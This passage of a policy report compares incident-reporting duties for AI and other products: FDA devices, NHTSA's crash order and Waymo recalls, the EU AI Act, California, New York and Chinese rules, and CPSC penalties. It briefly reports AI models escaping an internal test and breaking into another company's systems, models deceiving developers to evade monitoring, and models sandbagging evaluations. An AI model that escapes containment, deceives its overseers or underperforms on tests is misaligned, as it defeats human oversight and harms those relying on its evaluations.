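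These plans reduce the number of applications, but the manufacturer still has to test every update. The FDA gives up its chance to look at each result before patients are exposed to the new version. It has approved the design of the test, but the manufacturer runs it and decides whether the device has passed. The FDA therefore relies more on the manufacturer's word for each update, and monitoring is meant to catch cases where that trust was misplaced.

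Outside these plans, reporting has had little effect on AI devices. A hospital can search MAUDE for known problems, but it will find no failure rate and often no cause, so it still has to trust the manufacturer's figures or run its own evaluation. The 510(k) route still requires no new trial on patients. None of these studies measured whether manufacturers choose to test more because they might later have to report a failure.

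### Cars that nobody approves first

An American carmaker certifies that a new model meets federal safety standards and can sell it without prior approval. NHTSA can later test the vehicle, investigate it and order a recall. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors but don't test how well software drives. A company whose vehicle can't meet a standard may apply for an exemption. Karl Bode of the website Techdirt (2026) wrote in September that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi already operating in Austin, because Tesla hadn't gone through the exemption process.

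NHTSA therefore had no official test results for automated driving, and it has acknowledged that its crash information used to be limited and inconsistent. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order, which requires the companies it names to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control the speed but require a human to pay attention the whole time.

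A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, the deadline depends on what happened:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
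| A tow truck removes a vehicle | 5 days | No report |
| Other damage of more than $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Other damage of $1,000 or less | 15th of the next month, but only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint. The company must report the crash even if it hasn't verified the claim or disagrees with it.

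Under the device rule, HeartFlow had to judge whether its product might have contributed to an injury, whereas a car company only has to know that the system was on and that, say, an airbag opened. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted an objective definition to limit companies' subjective judgments. Companies have less room to argue that an event falls below the threshold, but they can still leave facts out of their reports. NHTSA penalized the robotaxi company Cruise for omitting from its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

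The deadlines used to be stricter. Companies at first had 24 hours to report a crash (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021). A second version of the order added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The 2025 version gave companies five days even for the worst crashes. It also ended duplicate reports of the same crash and stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi. A fall in the count after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new rules rather than a change in safety.

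In 2026, NHTSA asked for permission to keep collecting the reports for another three years and received 14 comments, most of them supportive. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026), which represents state licensing agencies, called the order NHTSA's primary structured source of timely, mandatory data on how these systems perform on the road. NHTSA left the order unchanged and plans to make it a permanent regulation. It expects reports of about 9,100 crashes a year.

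### Crashes without miles

The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so crash counts can mislead in the same way as the counts of blocked arteries for two stents. Suppose company A reports 60 crashes and its cars drove 30 million miles, while company B reports 10 and its cars drove 1 million. A had 2 crashes per million miles and B had 10.

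If crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 18 crashes per million miles for Company B and about 1.5 to 2.6 for Company A. Company B's 10 crashes are therefore enough to show that its crash rate is higher, as long as the mileage is reported. Without the mileage, a reader would probably rank the two companies in the wrong order.

Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage. NHTSA refused, saying that the order is an "early-warning mechanism" and not a way to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. This is a reasonable answer for a regulator looking for defects, because an investigator who reads that a car drove into a closed gate can see a problem without knowing the mileage. Reports without mileage are less helpful to a city deciding which robotaxi company to allow, or to a researcher checking whether a company's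 safety claims are true.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, publishes its mileage, so outsiders can estimate its crash rate. That rate combines crashes it must legally report with mileage it publishes voluntarily. The rate also depends on driving conditions, since a car that stays on quiet, sunny streets should crash less often than one that drives in snow.

The share of crashes reported also varies. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, robotaxis usually record a crash in detail and send the data to the company. Many cars with Level 2 assistance belong to private owners and transmit little or no data, so the manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the owner calls. A carmaker with good data links can therefore appear more dangerous than one without them. Companies must report only the crashes they know about, which gives them a reason not to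 build better links.

### What reports revealed about Waymo

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after 22 reports of Waymo cars hitting objects such as gates, chains and parked vehicles, or appearing to disobey traffic signs. A year later, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Such recalls usually mean a software update, and Waymo had already fixed the fault in newer software. Waymo had tested its cars for years in simulation and on public roads, but some collisions with thin barriers still happened in service. The company would have known about them without a reporting order because its cars record their trips. The reports mattered because they let NHTSA learn of the collisions too and investigate whether separate minor crashes had a common cause.

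The order would have missed some of Waymo's more worrying failures. It defines a crash as a physical impact, so a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger a report. NHTSA investigated Waymo after its cars did this in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 and mentioned no collisions in the filing. NHTSA was asked to add near misses to the order but declined because of the extra work for companies. It said it also relies on complaints and media reports.

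Those other sources have since given reason to doubt the repair. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in an online register of AI cases, says that NHTSA began examining on November 6, 2026 whether the school bus fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the new software. Mileage figures are missing here too, and Waymo's fleet grew during the nearly one year between the fix and the query, so the rate of incidents per mile may have fallen even though most incidents came after the fix. But the fix clearly didn't end the problem, and outsiders could learn that without relying on Waymo's account.

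In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after several had driven into closed freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). It also suspended freeway trips. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, saying that three of its cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame.

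Days later Waymo announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, though another report gave 3,871. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy.

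The two freeway recalls suggest that Waymo's tests hadn't covered the variety of ways a road crew can close a lane. Discovering this gap didn't require a crash, because workers and police can easily see a car in a closed lane. The recalls may involve different software faults, so they don't prove that the June repair failed.

### From crash reports to driving tests

For vehicles, reporting has made the biggest difference to trust. NHTSA no longer has to wait for a company to decide that its software was at fault in a crash, and it compares the companies' reports with police records, news stories and complaints. These checks still do not provide an independent safety rating, because calculating a crash rate requires the company's mileage data.

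Errors on the road may lead the government to require more testing before release, which would be the opposite of replacing testing with reporting. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, after cars drove through construction zones, failed to stop for school buses and got in the way of emergency crews. According to an agenda entry published by the Office of Management and Budget (2026), the tests should be objective, practicable and repeatable. NHTSA is also removing some equipment rules for driverless vehicles, such as the requirement for a brake pedal, but it presents this as dropping rules written for human drivers rather than as a reward for reporting.

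The crash reports only partly explain the planned tests, since several of the failures that prompted the tests involved no crash. NHTSA's top official, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Until the rules are finished, each company decides how much to test its driving software, and the order doesn't require companies to submit any record of those tests.

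## What AI laws require developers to report, and the penalties they set

Most laws written specifically for AI require developers to do some testing or disclose it, as well as to file reports, whereas NHTSA's crash order requires only reports. The texts of the AI laws are good evidence of what developers must do and what penalties they risk by not reporting, but not of whether they comply.

The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It has separate reporting rules for two kinds of AI. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or scoring borrowers, and AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. General-purpose models with systemic risk are the most capable models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. The Act calls the developer the "provider"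 and an organization that uses the product the "deployer".

### High-risk systems in the European Union

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out post-market monitoring, the EU's term for post-deployment monitoring. The provider must actively collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the monitoring must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must also write a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. The Commission, the EU's executive, was going to impose a standard form for the plan. According to the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

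This duty reaches problems that nobody complains about, such as the sepsis alarm's missed cases.

Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives these deadlines:

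| What happened | Latest day for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after awareness |
| Someone died | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| A "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days after awareness |

These deadlines are the latest a provider can report. It must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects the system was the cause. If the provider doesn't have all the facts in time, it can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

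The deadline runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so it can start before the provider knows about it. Suppose an employer discovers on March 1 that its CV-screening tool has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, and tells the vendor on March 10. If the employer's awareness counts, the vendor must report by March 16, six days after it was told. Article 73 doesn't specify when a deployer's awareness counts.

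The report goes to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the country where the incident occurred. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must also notify the Commission.

Developers' reporting duties depend largely on what counts as "serious". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts any condition that puts a person in hospital as serious harm to health. Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission proposes a much higher threshold for fundamental rights, covering only infringements that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale. A scoring system that excludes everyone from certain neighborhoods would qualify, but one unfair loan refusal probably wouldn't.

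Under Article 73, a provider doesn't have to report a high-risk system's dangerous mistake if an employee catches it before it leads to harm. American medical device law does require reports of dangerous malfunctions that hurt nobody.

The dosing assistant would probably count as a medical device in Europe, and the AI Act mostly leaves such devices to medical device law. Its maker would report the child's illness under that law, and the AI Act would require it to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

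After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The Commission's draft gives software updates and changes to log files as examples of alterations. This rule could matter a lot in practice, because engineers often want to patch a system before investigating. It needn't delay an urgent fix much, since the provider doesn't need the authority's permission.

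### When the high-risk duties start

The EU has changed the timetable for Article 73, but many pages still give the old start date of August 2, 2026. They include the copy of the article on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the consultation page for the draft guidance, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), and a law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The date was still correct when the Commission and the law firm wrote.

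Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the EU AI Act. These sections now apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the new list of dates doesn't mention them. Formally, they still follow the Act's general start date and have applied since August 2, 2026.

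Both articles have almost nothing to apply to at present, because they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, do not apply yet. Until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so nobody has a duty to monitor or report one.

Other parts of the regulation fit this reading. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due only three months before December 2027. The EU is also moving AI in machinery under separate machinery rules, which must reflect Articles 72 and 73 by August 2028, when the other requirements for AI in products start to apply. The opposite reading seems weak because it would require companies to report on a category of product that doesn't legally exist yet. A lawyer could still defend it by pointing out that legislators knew how to postpone an article by name and didn't do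 so here.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the EU AI Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterward. Selling a single unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A CV-screening tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and keeps its design could therefore stay in use for years without its vendor having any duty to report under Article 73. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Vendors that want to avoid the reporting duty have a reason to launch early and put off major improvements.

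The authorities weren't ready for August 2026 anyway. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written that summer, reports that the Commission hadn't published its final guidance on Article 73, which was due a year earlier. Several governments hadn't yet appointed authorities to supervise AI systems. Only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a final contact point.

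### The most capable general-purpose models

The duty has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, although models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate other models.

Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in days. Those deadlines are in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers may rely on such codes to demonstrate that they comply with Article 55 (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*). A company that hasn't signed must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

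The Code's deadlines for a first report also depend on the harm:

| What the model led to | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | Within 5 days |
| Death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

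*The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice Key Takeaways*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, attributes the two-day and five-day reporting deadlines to the AI Act itself, but the Act has no five-day deadline.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), after its first report the company must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company that learned of a breach on March 1 and resolved it on June 1 would have to send its first report by March 6 and its last by July 31. The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and the root cause.

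Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. This should make it harder for a developer to protect itself by not finding out about incidents, which is a weakness of the American crash order. The Code defines near misses but calls for data on them only as background to a serious incident, so a near miss doesn't trigger a report by itself.

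The European Commission published its form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cites the Commission's statement that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That statement may reassure a company's lawyers, but it gives the company less protection than a safe harbor would.

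It is unclear how far the duty covers harm during testing. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), post-market monitoring starts when a model goes on the market, but a developer may run dangerous tests months earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into part of another company's systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that the Act may not cover similar ones in future.

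### From a request for information to a fine

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It can start by requesting documents and information. If the answers aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, with access to the model or its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then tell the provider to comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

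The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also impose a fine before this process ends if the provider ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to the model.

The AI Office's power to evaluate models could do the most to reduce reliance on developers' internal testing, since the office could check a developer's results with its own tests. An incident report may give it a reason to run those tests and help it decide what to test.

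These powers began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The office also opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, so it doesn't have to depend on what developers choose to report.

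In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents. That month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarized an open letter urging the EU to use its other powers too, including evaluations, market removal and fines. The signatories, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results.

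The 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose maker developed the underlying model as well. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, it would report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. For these systems, the AI Office can:

- inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff
- order the company to give access to the system and explain it
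- order the company to keep relevant data, which could stop it from deleting the conversations that an investigation needs
- make a company's promises to improve legally binding.

The AI Office can request information about one of these systems through a simple request or a formal decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but if it answers, the information must be correct. If the company ignores a formal decision, the AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day. A large developer might well worry more about these daily penalties than about a single fine years later.

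For all other high-risk systems, enforcement depends on national authorities, and the penalty for failing to report is less clear. The Act lists the obligations that carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and Article 73 isn't among them. The list does include the duty to have a quality management system, which must contain procedures for reporting incidents. A company with no such procedures could therefore face the full fine. If it had good procedures but didn't follow them, the penalty might depend on national law. The amendments resolve this only for systems under the AI Office, which can fine any infringement up to the same maximum.

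### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws cover far fewer events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose their reporting duties from 2027. All three use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident, which covers these events:

- someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
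- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold.

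Suppose the dosing assistant ran on such a model and its wrong doses put 60 children in hospital over a year. None of these cases would count as a critical safety incident, because no one stole the model, lost control of it or was deceived by it, and a wrong dose isn't one of the listed dangers. The state laws therefore require almost no reporting of ordinary errors, although most of what testers could learn from a reporting system would come from those errors.

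Deception is the only event on the list that developers must report even if it harmed nobody. The definition excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. This exception makes sense under Polinsky and Shavell's model, in which a duty to disclose bad results discourages testing. A developer can test whether its model will deceive it without having to report that the model did. But the developer may have to report the same behavior if it finds it while monitoring ordinary use, so it still has some reason not to monitor too closely.

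California requires developers to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident. New York's deadline may be less strict than it looks. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred, so a developer that took three weeks to decide could still report on time.

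Developers' reports to California are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the developers. Outsiders will therefore learn less about a particular developer's record than they can about a device maker's from the FDA's public database. But a developer has less reason to hide an incident if the report won't become public.

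In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller developers of models the law covers have the same duty to report, but the penalty provision doesn't apply to them. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and members of the public can't sue under the law.

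The state fines are tiny for the companies concerned. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The maximum EU fine for the same company is $600 million. The state fines alone give a leading developer very little reason to report, though a public lawsuit by the attorney general could do more damage than the fine.

Employees may be the stronger safeguard in California. SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer cannot legally punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If it does, they can sue. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates on the investigation.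 An engineer in another department who notices a problem might not be covered. New York's RAISE Act has no such provision, so employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### China's duty to report illegal content

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* identified China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California passed its law two months later.

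China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 2023. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through steps such as further model training, and report to the relevant authorities. The measures set no deadline in days. Penalties come from China's cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws have no suitable provision, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

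China's duty concerns what a model is allowed to produce more than whether it works. Illegal content there includes political speech that is legal elsewhere, but might not include a wrong dose of medicine. The Chinese measures do explicitly link an error to a change in the model, whereas a Californian developer can report an incident without changing anything.

Elsewhere, governments have so far not made reporting mandatory. The plans Australia announced in November 2026 aren't law yet, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so neither penalizes developers that fail to report.

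### Testing duties in the same laws

None of these laws lets a developer test less in exchange for reporting more. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system will have to test it before sale against metrics it has defined in advance, then consider post-market monitoring data when it reassesses the system's risks. At least as the law is written, testing and reporting complement each other, because what a provider learns from use should change what it tests.

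It will do less to reduce reliance on the provider's word, because the provider of a CV-screening tool or a credit-scoring system assesses for itself whether the system meets the requirements. Among the sensitive uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside body's assessment, though AI in regulated products can also need one.

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models both to evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to report serious incidents. Under the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office a report on the model's risks before release. The signatory must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after release and hand it over on request.

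The Code also addresses some of the ways in which tests mislead. Evaluations must have "external validity", meaning the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. For accuracy within the test, the Code suggests large enough samples and repeated runs under different conditions. It also lists, as an example of deception, a model deliberately underperforming when it detects an evaluation. But nobody has to repeat a test to check whether it met these standards.

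The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary of their risk assessment only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary if the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer.

California requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments and explain how involved outside evaluators were. Neither document has to show a minimum number of tests. A large developer can face the same $1 million penalty for breaking its own framework or making a false statement about its risks. The penalty gives outsiders some reason to believe what the developer publishes, but it also encourages the developer to promise little in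 its framework.

California adopted neither the FDA's approach to high-risk devices nor the exemption for well-tested models that Bommasani and colleagues suggested, so reporting has not replaced any of the testing that the law requires so far. The AI laws that require developers to run tests or disclose them apply whether or not an incident occurs.

### One system and one cause

The effect of the EU's rules for high-risk systems will depend heavily on how authorities understand causation. Critics object that the Commission's draft guidance assumes a single AI system fails and directly causes harm, while many serious failures may involve several systems.

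The draft uses a familiar legal test: a malfunction caused the harm if, without the malfunction, the harm would not or probably would not have occurred in the form it took. This test works well when one faulty system misleads one doctor, but it can fail when two systems are wrong at once.

Suppose a hospital uses one AI system to read scans and another to estimate each patient's risk. Doctors investigate further only if both systems raise an alarm. A patient is seriously ill, both systems miss it, and the patient dies. If the scan reader had worked, the other system would still have stayed silent and the patient would still have died. The same is true the other way round. Under the draft's test, neither malfunction caused the death, so neither provider clearly has to report it, although both systems failed. (If one alarm were enough to make the doctors investigate, each failure would count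 as a cause and both providers would have to report.)

Harm can also build up without any clear malfunction. When several companies' pricing or trading systems react to one another, they might behave in ways that none of them would alone. Each provider could examine its own system, find that it had worked as intended, and conclude that it had nothing to report.

The Commission's draft partly addresses this problem by accepting indirect causes, such as a wrong analysis that leads a doctor to make the wrong decision. Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm, and Article 72 requires providers to analyze interactions with other AI systems where relevant. A cautious provider could report the patient's death on that basis and let the authority compare the two reports. But if both providers read the draft literally, the authority may receive no report. The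 Commission could solve the hospital case in its final guidance by asking whether a malfunction was enough, together with others, to cause the harm, instead of whether the harm would have happened without that malfunction.

The draft also suggests that the duty should not apply when an incident results from wrong and unexpected use or from unexpected user errors. If providers could dismiss user errors, they would leave out some of the most useful reports, since such errors were prominent among the harmful events in the Australian study of AI medical devices. However, a provider would have to show that the misuse wasn't reasonably foreseeable, which becomes harder each time the same mistake happens.

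### The duties compared

Illinois isn't listed separately because its definition and its 72-hour deadline match New York's.

| Law | Reporting threshold | Deadline | Recipient | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027 or August 2028) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the AI Office if the same company made the model and the system | National penalties; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under the AI Office |
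| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; restriction or recall of the model |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour alert | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
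| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Illegal content | No fixed number of days | Relevant authorities | Penalties under other laws; warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

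## How product-safety regulators enforce the duty to report

AI reporting laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. American regulators have decades of experience with companies that kept quiet about dangerous appliances and cars. Their files record what each company knew, when it knew it and the consequences of its silence, but not how many other companies kept quiet without being caught.

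### Fines for late reports

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act covers most household products. It requires a company to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) "immediately" if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Under the agency's rules, "immediately" means within 24 hours, although a company that isn't sure can normally take up to ten working days to investigate first. The duty can apply before anyone gets hurt, and the information can come from the company's own tests.

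Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, waited more than two years to tell the CPSC that its Tread+ treadmill could pull people and objects under its rear end. According to the settlement in CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), the company began receiving reports of the problem in December 2018. It started moving a warning label to the back of the machine and considered adding a guard, but it didn't notify the CPSC until March 4, 2021, the day after it learned that a six-year-old child had died. By then it had more than 150 reports, including 13 injuries.

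Peloton agreed to pay $19,065,000 without admitting the charges. The late report accounted for $16,025,000, the most the law allowed. That is about $128 for each of the 125,000 treadmills involved, which sold for more than $4,000 apiece. The other $3,040,000 was for delivering 38 treadmills after the recall, or $80,000 per treadmill.

The fine for the late report was so much smaller per machine because the law caps the total. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* section, each product counts as a separate offense with a maximum fine of $100,000, but the total for a related series of violations can't exceed $15 million. Without the cap on the total, Peloton's theoretical maximum would have been $12.5 billion. Inflation adjustments have since raised the limits to $120,000 and $17.15 million, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *CPSC Compliance*. The Consumer Federation of America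 (2026) calls such a fine "simply the cost of doing business" for a large corporation. A bill that five senators introduced in August 2026 would remove the cap on the total (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *CAP Act of 2026 Bill Text*, 2026).

Fixing a product quietly doesn't satisfy the duty. Johnson Health Tech received at least 874 reports of treadmills that sped up, stopped or changed speed unexpectedly, including 71 injuries. In 2021 it twice changed how it made the treadmills but still didn't report the problem, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). An AI developer that patched a dangerous fault and told nobody would break a rule like this one.

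Johnson Health Tech had already paid two penalties for similar failures, and Peter Feldman, the CPSC's acting chairman, acknowledges that money is sometimes not enough. The company must now appoint a permanent safety official, audit its compliance every year and send the CPSC sworn reports for three years (Feldman, 2026, *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*).

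The CPSC learned of Peloton's violation through the company's own late report. Once the agency knew about the child's death, it could ask what Peloton had known earlier, though it needed a subpoena to get some customers' contact details. The agency also takes complaints from the public and collects injury data from hospital emergency rooms. These sources work well for treadmills, since someone with a broken arm usually knows which machine caused it. A person who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never connect the advice to the harm.

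A company can't escape a civil penalty by not reading complaints it should have read. The law treats a company as knowing whatever a reasonable person in its position would have known by taking due care. NHTSA's crash order is weaker on this point, since it covers only crashes the company has heard about.

### Criminal charges against companies and executives

The duty under Section 15(b) also binds a company's directors, officers and agents personally. Anyone who knowingly and willfully breaks it can go to prison for up to five years.

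Gree, a Chinese manufacturer, sold more than 2 million dehumidifiers in the United States between 2007 and 2013. In September 2012, employees, including senior executives, learned that the machines could overheat and catch fire, and that customers had reported fires. They also knew they had to report this to the CPSC. According to the Justice Department's *Gree Appliance Companies Charged with Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers*, they waited about six months to report the fires and about nine to report the defects. Gree's American subsidiary kept selling the machines for at least six months after September 2012.

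Three Gree companies settled the criminal case in October 2021 for $91 million, which included $15.45 million they had already paid in civil penalties. They also agreed to compensate victims who hadn't yet received anything. The American subsidiary pleaded guilty.

In November 2023 a jury convicted two of the subsidiary's executives, Charley Loh and Simon Chu, of conspiracy and failing to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud, MyNewsLA reported. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38. According to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*, the evidence at trial included tests that had found defects in the dehumidifiers. The executives had kept those results from the regulator.

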